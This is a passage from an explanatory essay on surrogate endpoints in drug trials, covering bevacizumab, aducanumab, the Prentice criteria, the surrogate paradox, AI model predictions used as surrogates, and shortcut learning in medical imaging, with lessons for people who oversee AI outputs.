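| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |

The surrogate was therefore a poor guide for the FDA, because the delay in progression was much shorter in the later trials and no trial showed that the drug lengthened life. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) suggests that E2100 might have produced a "random high", because the researchers stopped it after only 65% of the planned events. Doctors in that trial also knew which women were getting the drug, which could have affected how they read the scans. An independent review that hid this information still found a large delay, but about a third of the patients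 had been lost to follow-up.

Across the three trials, 37% of women on bevacizumab had severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects, compared with 23% of women on chemotherapy alone. The FDA revoked the breast cancer approval in November 2011. Pazdur wrote in his memo that women who took the drug did not live any longer, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The confidence intervals are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but the company was required to show a benefit and had not done so.

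About 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking the drug when the FDA began the withdrawal. At a public hearing, some survivors credited it with saving their lives and called themselves "super-responders". They might have been right, but they could not know, because they had also taken chemotherapy. One member of a survivors' group pointed out that women who had suffered severe bleeding had not come to testify.

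### Four routes to failure

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out four ways a surrogate can mislead. Fleming later illustrated them in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

**The surrogate is not on the causal path.** Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Fleming said that using a drug to raise the mother's count late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count is only a sign of something else. If HDL is also only a sign of something else that affects heart disease, that partly explains why torcetrapib failed.

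**The treatment blocks only one of the ways the disease does damage.** The surrogate may improve while the disease continues to do damage in other ways. Bevacizumab probably fits this explanation best, since it slowed the tumor growth visible on scans but had no demonstrable effect on survival. But its side effects may have cancelled some of the benefit, and the trials cannot separate the two explanations.

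**The treatment bypasses the surrogate.** An effective drug then looks useless if judged by the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells are bad at killing bacteria. Researchers testing gamma-interferon planned to measure bacterial killing, partly to avoid giving half the children three placebo injections a week. They worried this might mislead them, so they ran a longer trial that counted infections. The drug reduced infections by 70% but had no effect on bacterial killing.

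**A drug can affect the body in ways unrelated to the disease.** The surrogate won't reflect these effects. Fleming classified both CAST and torcetrapib as examples of this problem.

This last route is the most dangerous. If the surrogate is off the causal path, or the drug works through only one path, the drug usually does less than people hoped. A drug that raises the death rate generally does some harm of its own, though pushing a surrogate too far can also be harmful. For example, even if suppressing extra beats had no benefit, that alone could not explain 37 extra deaths.

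A trial in patients with kidney failure shows how badly a correlation can mislead. It compared standard and high doses of Epogen, a drug that raises *haematocrit*, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Within each group, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by almost 10 points, so based on this correlation it should have cut the death rate by at least 25%. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher than with the standard dose. The correlation probably arose partly because healthier patients tend to have more red cells anyway. Blood clots probably caused some of the extra deaths.

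The same problems would arise if a drug company used Google's retinal score as a surrogate. If the score mostly reflects age, a drug could prevent many heart attacks but barely change the score, because it would not make patients younger. Cataract surgery might make the retinal photographs clearer and lower the score without helping the heart. A hospital could still use the score to decide whom to examine first, despite both problems. An overseer therefore needs to know whether people will use an AI output only to sort cases or also to judge whether a change has helped.

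### Aducanumab

The most contested use of accelerated approval concerns amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The antibody aducanumab removes amyloid. In an early trial called PRIME, higher doses removed more amyloid, and patients who lost more of it tended to decline less on one dementia scale, according to *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer’s Treatment Availability*. But two other tests of mental ability showed no difference between the drug and a placebo.

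The manufacturer, Biogen, then ran two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,650 patients each. It stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail, as *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* recounts. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on placebo, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*.

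The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Its advisory committee had opposed approval, and three members resigned after the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that the agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the main trials. Cummings, Aisen and colleagues (2021) argued the opposite in *Aducanumab produced a clinically meaningful benefit in association with amyloid lowering*. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

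The case for amyloid is stronger now than it was in 2021. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, a second antibody, lecanemab, removed most of the amyloid that scans could detect, and patients who took it declined 27% less over 18 months than patients on placebo. The FDA gave lecanemab traditional approval in 2023 and approved a third antibody, donanemab, a year later, after another large trial also found slower decline.

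These results make it more plausible that amyloid was a reasonable bet. But lecanemab's benefit was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which is small for a drug that removes most of the plaque, so amyloid may be one of several paths to dementia. The results also don't show that aducanumab worked. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate can be valid for one drug and fail for another in the same class.

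### How often the bet pays off

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed all 167 cancer uses that the FDA granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 (61%) had been converted to full approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still awaiting a decision. Almost a quarter of the uses with a final decision had therefore been withdrawn. For drugs of every kind, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that 50% had been converted and 12% withdrawn by the end of 2021.

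Withdrawal can take a long time. Among approvals the FDA granted between 2002 and 2011 that were later withdrawn, the median time on the market was 9.7 years. Delay may also be a weak warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with a confirmed survival benefit reached full approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest.

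Conversion to regular approval is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial again used a surrogate endpoint. A company can therefore confirm that its drug delays tumour growth without finding out whether patients live longer. An AI developer would make the same mistake by treating agreement between two models' unverifiable answers as confirmation.

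### Surrogates that have held up

Some surrogates have worked well. Trials of several classes of drug have shown that lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, and that the size of the fall predicts the size of the benefit. Regulators can therefore approve new drugs in those classes on evidence that they lower blood pressure. Fleming thought a drug that kept HIV undetectable for a year would very probably prevent illness and death in patients whose immune systems were already badly damaged. He was less sure about newly infected people, for whom illness and death were much further off.

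Fleming's other example of a successful surrogate is recurrence in colon cancer. An analysis of 18 randomised trials found that chemotherapy after surgery improved survival in proportion to how much it delayed or prevented recurrence. But recurrence in this disease comes soon before death, so measuring it instead of survival saves only a modest amount of time. "Surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least," Fleming said. This is discouraging for people overseeing AI, who most need a surrogate when the true answer is far off.

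Most surrogates have much less evidence supporting them. The FDA lists more than 200 that have supported approvals or could do so, but it doesn't say how strong the evidence for each one is. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites a review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis combining several trials to check whether effects on the surrogate matched effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

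The Institute for Progress nevertheless wants more use of good surrogates, because each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies tend to avoid diseases in which patients survive for a long time. The FDA relies on surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and a 2015 study cited by the institute found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner increases research investment by 7% to 23%. More investment is only useful if the resulting drugs work, but requiring final outcomes in every trial would leave some treatments undiscovered, and in the early years of HIV people would have died while the trials ran.

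The harm from waiting depends on how long the outcome takes to arrive. The CAST researchers needed to follow about 1,500 patients for an average of ten months. If the patients already taking such drugs faced the same risk as those in the trial, the drugs would have caused about 4,800 extra deaths for every 100,000 patients treated for that long.

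## When does a stand-in measure give the right answer?

Statisticians have tried to set conditions that a surrogate should meet before anyone relies on it. Early researchers generally called a measure a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome and made biological sense. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter definition, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome.

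In statistical notation, Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate and T is the true outcome. The distribution of the outcome is f(T) across all patients and f(T|Z) among patients who got a particular treatment. If the treatment has no effect on the outcome, the two are the same. Prentice's definition is that f(S|Z) = f(S) exactly when f(T|Z) = f(T).

Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, point out. Statisticians therefore use four criteria, known as the *Prentice criteria*, that they can check in a single trial:

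- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S|Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T|Z) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T|S) ≠ f(T).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome: f(T|S, Z) = f(T|S).

The last one, the independence criterion, matters most. Suppose the surrogate is blood pressure and the outcome is a stroke. Patients with the same blood pressure must then have the same risk of stroke whether or not they take the drug. Blood pressure fails the criterion if the drug has a side effect that causes strokes, or if it prevents strokes in some way other than lowering blood pressure.

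Prentice used mammography to show how hard this is to satisfy. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, so that they would not have to wait as long. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers left out almost never kill, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Researchers still disagree about this surrogate, according to *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, and at least one large screening trial uses it as its main endpoint.

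A surrogate can also meet the criteria for one treatment but not another. Prentice suggested that smoking histories might be a fair surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons. The same histories would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

### A marker that improves while more patients die

In a hypothetical trial where only the independence criterion fails, half the patients get a drug, half get nothing, and each patient has a blood marker that is either good or bad.

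| Group | Patients with a good marker | Death risk with a good marker | Death risk with a bad marker | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Treated | 80% | 11% | 16% | 12% |

The last column is a weighted average. For untreated patients it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%, and for treated patients it is 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 16% = 12%.

If the researchers had measured only the marker and taken the death risks from untreated patients, they would have predicted that 6% of treated patients would die (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%). They would have concluded that the drug prevents a quarter of deaths, when it actually increases deaths by half.

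The marker meets the other three criteria. The drug improves the marker and changes the death rate, and patients with a good marker die less often (9% against 11.5% when both groups are pooled). But treated patients have a death risk 6 percentage points higher than untreated patients with the same marker, so the marker fails the independence criterion. This is the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still does harm. The trial of high-dose Epogen in the previous section followed the same pattern.

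In this example, the marker correctly indicates that the drug affects the death rate but gives the wrong direction for the effect, which is worse than giving no signal.

### Why passing the test proves little

To test the independence criterion, researchers usually fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from both the surrogate and the treatment. The surrogate passes unless the treatment still has a significant effect in this model. A surrogate can therefore pass just because the trial was too small to detect any remaining effect of the treatment.

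With 100 patients in each group of the invented trial, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The researchers would usually find no significant difference, and the deadly marker would pass. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin would be under 3 points and the marker would almost certainly fail. A surrogate therefore tends to look better in a smaller, weaker trial.

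Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value is also unfair, even when the trial assigned the drug at random. Treatment can change the marker, so the treated patients who still have a bad value may be unusually sick people whom the drug couldn't help. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that this kind of test cannot support causal claims about a surrogate.

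Even a surrogate that meets the independence criterion can give the wrong answer if it has more than two levels. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed an example with 500 patients in each group. In both groups, the risk of a bad outcome is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the level of the surrogate. The treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level to the low-risk level and another 100 to the high-risk level. This is a large effect on the surrogate, but 280 patients in each group still have the bad outcome. Prentice had ruled out such exactly balanced cases by assumption and thought the assumption would usually be harmless.

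Requiring the treatment to affect the outcome creates a more practical difficulty, because if a trial has already shown convincingly that the drug affects survival, nobody needs a surrogate for that trial.

### The proportion explained

In 1992 the statistician Laurence Freedman and two colleagues suggested replacing the pass-or-fail test with an estimate. Their *proportion explained* is meant to be the share of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate:

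PE = 1 − β<sub>S</sub>/β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β<sub>S</sub> is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. PE is 1 if the adjustment removes the whole effect and 0 if it removes none of it.

In the invented trial, the drug raises the death rate by 4 points overall and by 6 points among patients with the same marker. PE is therefore 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, but a marker can't explain −50% of an effect. The drug appears to prevent 2 deaths per 100 patients by improving the marker and to cause 6 by some other route, and PE isn't a proportion when the two effects have opposite signs. If the other route had caused only 2 deaths per 100, the overall effect would have been zero and PE would have been undefined.

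The same problem occurs with real data. In a later paper, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues used the time until cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival in two ovarian cancer trials and got a PE of 1.34. In a trial of a drug for macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision, PE was 0.61, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 1.41, so the trial gave almost no information about PE. Freedman's group had wanted the lower end of the interval to be above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. According to Buyse and Molenberghs, only trials with a massively significant effect on the outcome could meet this requirement, and these are rare.

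### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and their colleagues argued that researchers should measure how well a surrogate has worked across many trials instead of asking whether it is valid in one. Their method separates two associations that people often confuse.

*Individual-level association* is how well a patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome. Statisticians measure it by adjusting for treatment and for differences between trials, then calculating how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related across patients.

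*Trial-level association* is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Each trial supplies a single pair of numbers, the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome. The statistician plots one point per trial and fits a line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). For a new trial that has measured only the surrogate, the simplest version of the method predicts:

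effect on outcome = average past effect on outcome + slope × (new effect on surrogate − average past effect on surrogate)

A surrogate can be strongly associated with patients' outcomes even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. When patients take drugs before surgery, the tissue the surgeon removes sometimes contains no remaining cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In 12 trials, patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse, progression or death of patients without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the same trials, a drug's effect on the complete response rate barely predicted its effect on those later events.

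The table gives the trial-level R² for this surrogate and some others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, breast cancer before surgery | Time without relapse, progression or death | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0–0.25) |
| Time without relapse or death, HER2-positive breast cancer after surgery | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
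| Time without progression or death, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
| The same surrogate, later analysis | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

A trial that uses the second surrogate might finish in half the time, because it counts relapses as well as deaths. HER2-positive tumours carry too much of a growth-promoting protein, and patients treated for them tend to live for years. It took about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. The 0.85 is slightly inflated, though, because the analysis left out one trial that didn't fit.

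The colorectal result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to validate a surrogate once and keep using it. The surrogate and the way doctors measured it stayed the same, but the treatment options changed. Patients in the earlier trials had few other drugs to try after their cancer progressed. Later patients had more, and what happened after progression had more influence on how long they lived.

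Buyse and his co-authors think the most important reason for such failures is that doctors act on the surrogate. If a breast cancer patient doesn't have a complete response, her doctor may give her stronger treatment after surgery. More patients then get the stronger treatment if they started on a drug that produces fewer complete responses, and survival can end up the same on either drug. This can destroy the trial-level association even when the surrogate lies on the causal path.

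#### Why one large trial is not enough

Adding patients to a trial makes the estimate of the individual-level association more precise, but the trial still contributes only one point to the trial-level plot. With one point, researchers can only draw a line from zero through it and assume that every future drug will fall on that line. Buyse and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

Their own ovarian cancer data came from four trials with 1,194 patients, too few trials for the method. They got round this by treating most of the individual hospitals as separate trials, which gave them 50 data points. The trial-level R² was about 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89, so they concluded that time to progression was a usable surrogate. But most patients died within a year of progression, so using the surrogate would have saved little time.

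In the macular degeneration trial, the surrogate was a patient's eyesight at 6 months and the outcome was the same patient's eyesight at 12 months. The trial-level R² across 36 hospitals was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. The team judged both too low, even though the surrogate and the outcome were measured with the same eye test.

The team also ran simulations to see how many trials the full method needs. When treatment effects varied little from trial to trial, the calculation reached a solution 98% of the time with 50 trials and 44% of the time with 10. The trials also have to differ from one another, because a line fitted to 50 nearly identical points gives little guidance about trials unlike them.

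To judge whether a particular result on the surrogate is good enough to act on, statisticians use the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a statistically significant effect on the outcome. Suppose past trials suggest that each month's delay in progression adds half a month of life, and that predictions for a new trial are uncertain by two months either way. A drug that delays progression by three months has a predicted benefit of 1.5 months, with a range from −0.5 to 3.5, so it might shorten lives. The threshold is four months, because only a longer delay puts the whole range above zero. If no realistic drug could delay progression that long, the surrogate is of little use, even if its R² is high.

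Most evidence about AI predictions is individual-level. Google's retinal result came from thousands of patients but only one network, tested on cases that nobody had tried to change. Trial-level evidence would require measuring both the AI output and the true outcome for each of many interventions.

### Five criteria for using a surrogate in a new trial

Even a good record across past trials has to be extended to a new one, and statistics can't do that alone. Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, combines two statistical criteria with three that depend on clinical and biological judgement:

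1. The *sample size multiplier* must be acceptable. Predicting an effect is less precise than observing it, so a trial that uses the surrogate needs more patients. The multiplier is how many times more.
2. The *prediction separation score* should be above 1. This is the gap between the largest and smallest effects that the surrogate predicts across past trials, divided by the width of the uncertainty around a typical prediction. Below 1, the surrogate can't clearly tell the best past treatments from the worst.
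3. The new treatment must work by a biological mechanism similar to those of the past treatments.
4. Patients must receive similar further treatments after doctors observe the surrogate.
5. There must be a negligible risk of harmful side effects that appear after doctors observe the surrogate.

Researchers can compute the first two criteria from past trials, but they have to argue for the other three. Each of those three addresses a failure that has happened. The fourth addresses the failure of the colorectal surrogate, which weakened because later treatments changed. The fifth addresses the failure in CAST, where the deaths came after doctors had seen the surrogate improve. Baker considers the whole set an "appropriately high bar" for a definitive treatment recommendation.

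The third criterion is the most awkward for new technology, because the past record counts least for drugs with new mechanisms, which are often the ones people most want to test quickly.

Another approach, *principal stratification*, compares what would happen to the same patient with and without the treatment. One of its requirements, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, is causal necessity, which means the treatment can affect the outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate. This requirement is sensible but hard to check, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. In the invented trial, 60% of untreated patients have a bad marker. If the drug never makes a marker worse, it would have improved two-thirds of those markers, but the data don't show which ones.

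### Can an AI prediction be the surrogate?

So far the surrogates have been things that doctors already measured. In 2026 the economist Katherine Baicker and the physician Ziad Obermeyer proposed using AI predictions instead, in an article in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to Shaywitz (2026) in *AI in Practice*, they argue that researchers normally choose a surrogate based on how they think a disease works, and are often wrong. Baicker and Obermeyer would train an AI model on routine heart traces, scans, laboratory results and clinical notes to predict each patient's long-term outcome. The predicted probability would serve as the surrogate, and ideally it would change in proportion to a drug's true effect.

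The idea is attractive because a model can use thousands of measurements at once. A cholesterol test would not reveal that a drug that helps the heart also harms the kidneys, but a prediction that also draws on kidney tests might. Shaywitz, who has worked in the drug industry, finds the idea promising but unproven. His practical test is whether a company would trust the prediction enough to abandon a favourite drug because of it.

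The idea builds on the *surrogate index*, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out in 2019. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method, which needs two datasets. One contains people's short-term measurements and long-term outcomes. The other contains short-term measurements for treated and untreated people whose outcomes are still unknown. The researcher trains a model on the first dataset to predict the outcome from the measurements, applies it to the second, and subtracts the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people.

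This gives the size of an effect as well as its direction, which Prentice's definition does not guarantee. But the method needs the treated and untreated groups to be comparable after adjusting for known differences, and it needs its own version of the independence criterion. The invented trial shows what happens when that criterion fails. A model trained on untreated patients would learn, correctly, that a good marker means a 5% risk of death and a bad one means 10%. Its average prediction would be 8% for the untreated group and 6% for the treated group, so the estimated effect would be 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The true effect is 4 more deaths per 100, so the model is wrong about the drug even though its predictions for untreated patients are accurate.

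### Predictions before and after treatment

Dean and colleagues developed a version that needs no untreated comparison group for the drug. They train a model to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of people who never had the treatment. For each treated patient, they then take one ECG from before the treatment and one from after.

Both predictions have to refer to the same date. Suppose the two ECGs are two years apart and the researchers want to know about heart failure five years after the second. The model predicts seven years ahead from the first ECG to estimate what would have happened without treatment, and five years ahead from the second. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the treatment.

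Dean and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer for a perfect model under six assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means here | Testable? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The treatment is one well-defined thing, and what researchers observe is what that treatment produces | No |
| Positivity | Every ECG from a treated patient could also have come from someone in the training group | Yes |
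| Markov covariate sufficiency | Once the model has a later ECG, an earlier one adds nothing | Yes |
| Counterfactual baseline sufficiency | For an untreated person, the earlier ECG predicts the outcome as well as a slightly later one would | Yes |
| Comparability | Without treatment, ECGs and outcomes are related in the same way in both groups | No |
| Surrogacy | After treatment, ECGs and outcomes are still related in that same way | No |

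Surrogacy is the independence criterion adapted to measurements over time. It requires that every way the drug changes the risk of heart failure shows up on the ECG, and that the model has learned how those ECG changes relate to the risk from people who never took the drug. Researchers can't test this while the treated patients' outcomes are unknown, so they have to argue for it from what they know about the drug.

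If an AI tool only automates an existing measurement, as AIM-NASH does for liver biopsies, it is easy to argue that an accurate tool can stand in for the pathologist's score. This is much harder to argue for a model that detects heart failure from ECGs, since doctors don't traditionally use ECGs to diagnose heart failure and it's not entirely clear which features the model relies on.

#### Two equally accurate models

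A simulation by Dean and colleagues separates accuracy from surrogacy. The simulated patients have two hidden traits that contribute equally to the outcome, and the treatment changes only the first. Dean and colleagues trained models on imperfect measurements of these traits.

One model had a poor measurement of the first trait and a perfect measurement of the second, while another had the reverse. The traits matter equally in untreated patients, so the models were about equally accurate, each explaining just over half of the variation in outcomes. The treatment's true effect, calculated from the simulation's equations, is about 0.66 units. But the model with the poor measurement of the first trait underestimated this effect by 0.53 units, or about four-fifths, while the other model was off by only 0.01.

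An overseer could not have used any accuracy score on untreated patients to work out which model to use. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the effect. A model that explained 81% of the variation, but measured the first trait with a slight error, estimated the effect much worse than the one that explained 52% and measured that trait perfectly.

#### Correcting the estimate with a few real outcomes

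If researchers can learn the true outcomes for some treated patients, they can measure how wrong the model is and subtract the error. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, a method for combining many cheap predictions with a small number of observed outcomes. Dean and colleagues' version has three parts:

corrected effect = average predicted effect + average error on treated patients − average error on untreated patients

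Each error is the true outcome minus the prediction. The untreated patients must be people whose data played no part in training the model.

In the invented trial, the predicted effect was −2 points. Suppose the researchers follow 300 randomly chosen treated patients until the outcome is known, and 12% of them die. The model had predicted 6%, so its error on treated patients is +6 points. Its error on untreated patients is zero. The corrected effect is −2 + 6 − 0 = +4 points, which is the true effect. With 300 patients, the margin of error would be about 3.7 points either way, just small enough to show that the drug is harmful.

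The correction removes the need for the surrogacy assumption, but the other five assumptions must still hold. The held-out untreated patients must also resemble the treated patients before treatment, although the researchers can relax this requirement by giving more weight to the untreated patients who most resemble the treated ones.

Even when real outcomes are available, adding a model's predictions can make the estimate more precise, provided that the real outcomes are used to correct them. In the simulation with the misleading model, Dean and colleagues gave the method true outcomes for 5% of the patients. The average error fell from 0.53 to about 0.03, and the confidence interval was 0.63 units wide, compared with 0.89 when they used only the real outcomes. With a nearly perfect surrogate, the interval shrank to about 0.10.

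#### Two cancer drugs and one heart model

Dean and colleagues then tried the method on real patients. They had 491,090 ECGs recorded at the University of California, San Francisco between 1980 and 2021, and they trained a model to predict heart failure up to 15 years ahead. Its AUC averaged 0.847. They excluded from the training data everyone who had taken either of two breast cancer treatments, anthracyclines or trastuzumab. Anthracyclines are chemotherapy drugs that can do lasting structural damage to the heart. Trastuzumab, which targets HER2-positive tumours, raises the risk of heart failure by interfering with signals in heart cells, and doctors think this harm is usually reversible.

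The team checked the testable assumptions first. The ECGs of treated patients overlapped heavily with the training ECGs in a simplified plot, though such a plot can hide differences that affect the model's output. Giving the model an additional earlier ECG changed its AUC by only 0.016, and giving it an additional later one changed it by only 0.013. The first change is still about three times its standard error, so the assumption behind it is probably only approximately true.

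The researchers then estimated each treatment's effect on heart failure for 644 patients who took anthracyclines and 195 who took trastuzumab. They compared these estimates with a conventional analysis of real outcomes, which used breast cancer patients on other treatments as the control group. The uncorrected AI estimate was closer to the conventional result for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. After the correction, the AI estimates were consistent with the conventional results for both.

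Dean and colleagues suggest that the model detects the lasting damage from anthracyclines better than the mostly symptomless, reversible effect of trastuzumab. That is plausible, but it is hard to be sure with only 195 trastuzumab patients. The conventional analysis could also be wrong, since nobody assigned these treatments at random. The main result used the real outcomes of half the patients, many more than "a few", although the team reports similar results with fewer.

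The model had a single AUC, but how well it worked appeared to depend on which drug the patient had taken. An overseer who had seen it work for anthracyclines would have had some reason to trust it for trastuzumab, another breast cancer treatment that causes the same disease, and would have been misled.

The correction works only for averages. If the model underestimates risk by an average of 6 points across all treated patients, it may be right about most of them and badly wrong about a few, and the average doesn't show which patients those are. The method also requires real outcomes. For anthracyclines and trastuzumab, these were already on file because doctors have used both drugs for decades. For a new drug, a company could follow fewer patients but would have to wait just as long for their outcomes.

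## How can one tell a superhuman judgement from a shortcut?

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple neural networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The beer result is slightly higher than the 0.70 for Google's network, which predicted cardiac events from retinal photographs.

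Knee X-rays do not show what people drink. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, explains that networks that make such predictions often rely on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinic. Presumably people at some clinics drank less beer than people at others, so a network that recognised the clinic could beat chance. The researchers first altered the images to try to remove these cues, but this helped only a little. A network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and when the team blocked one cue, the network learned another that it had not used before.

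Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. It was easy to recognise here because the claim was absurd, but a claim can sound absurd and still be true. Before Google's result, most eye doctors would probably have found it odd that a retina could reveal a patient's sex, and other teams have since reproduced that finding. An overseer therefore needs a definition of a shortcut that doesn't depend on what seems plausible, and tests for it.

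### What makes a pattern a shortcut?

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts well in the available data but will not hold in the intended context of use. We therefore cannot tell whether a pattern is a shortcut without knowing what the prediction is for.

Suppose a hospital has a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one for patients too ill to leave their beds. Each month, 200 patients have a portable X-ray and 20% of them die, while 800 have a fixed one and 2% die. A network trained to predict death from these X-rays detects only which machine took the picture. Its AUC is about 0.77, and it predicts the correct total of 56 deaths a month.

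Whether the pattern is a shortcut depends on what it's used for and where. If the hospital only wants to forecast next month's deaths, the pattern isn't a shortcut, because it predicts them reliably even though it has nothing to do with anyone's lungs. At a second hospital, staff use the portable machine for everyone who arrives at night. If those patients are no sicker than the rest, the network's AUC there is 0.5. The pattern also fails at the first hospital once it buys portable machines for everyone. The network then predicts 200 deaths a month, but 56 patients die, as before.

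The use can also change within one hospital. A doctor deciding whom to see first already knows which patients can't leave their beds, so if she treats the network's score as new evidence, she counts the same fact twice. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about networks that detect fractures. It argues that a fully automatic system can benefit from such information, but a system that advises a radiologist should not use it without the radiologist's knowledge. In the paper's simulation, combining the image score with the patient's other data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a single model that allowed for the overlap. The loss was small, but a doctor would find the error hard to notice.

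Many researchers prefer a stricter definition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcuts as correlations that are predictive in the training data but not causally related to the task, and *SHORTKIT-ML* calls them non-causal and irrelevant to the task. This definition is useful because causal relationships often still hold when the machine or hospital changes, so an overseer who knew that a model relied on them would not have to foresee every change of policy.

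But causation doesn't separate the good patterns from the bad ones. A fracture line on an X-ray is an effect of the fracture, so the definition has to allow effects of a disease as well as causes. It then also has to allow the portable machine, which staff chose because the patient was ill. We could exclude the machine as irrelevant to the task, but we would first have to define the task, which depends on the context of use.

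Medically meaningful features can also be shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. The drain is a reasonable sign to use when counting past cases in a hospital's archive, but it is a shortcut when looking for patients who still need treatment, because most of them won't have a drain yet.

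The stricter view would also reject every pattern that nobody understands, including whatever distinguishes male from female retinas. Judgements based on such patterns are the superhuman ones an overseer most needs to assess. A known mechanism is still useful evidence because it gives a reason to expect the pattern to last, which is partly why the FDA asks for one. If shortcuts are defined by context of use, however, the overseer has to predict how a pattern will behave in conditions that may not exist yet.

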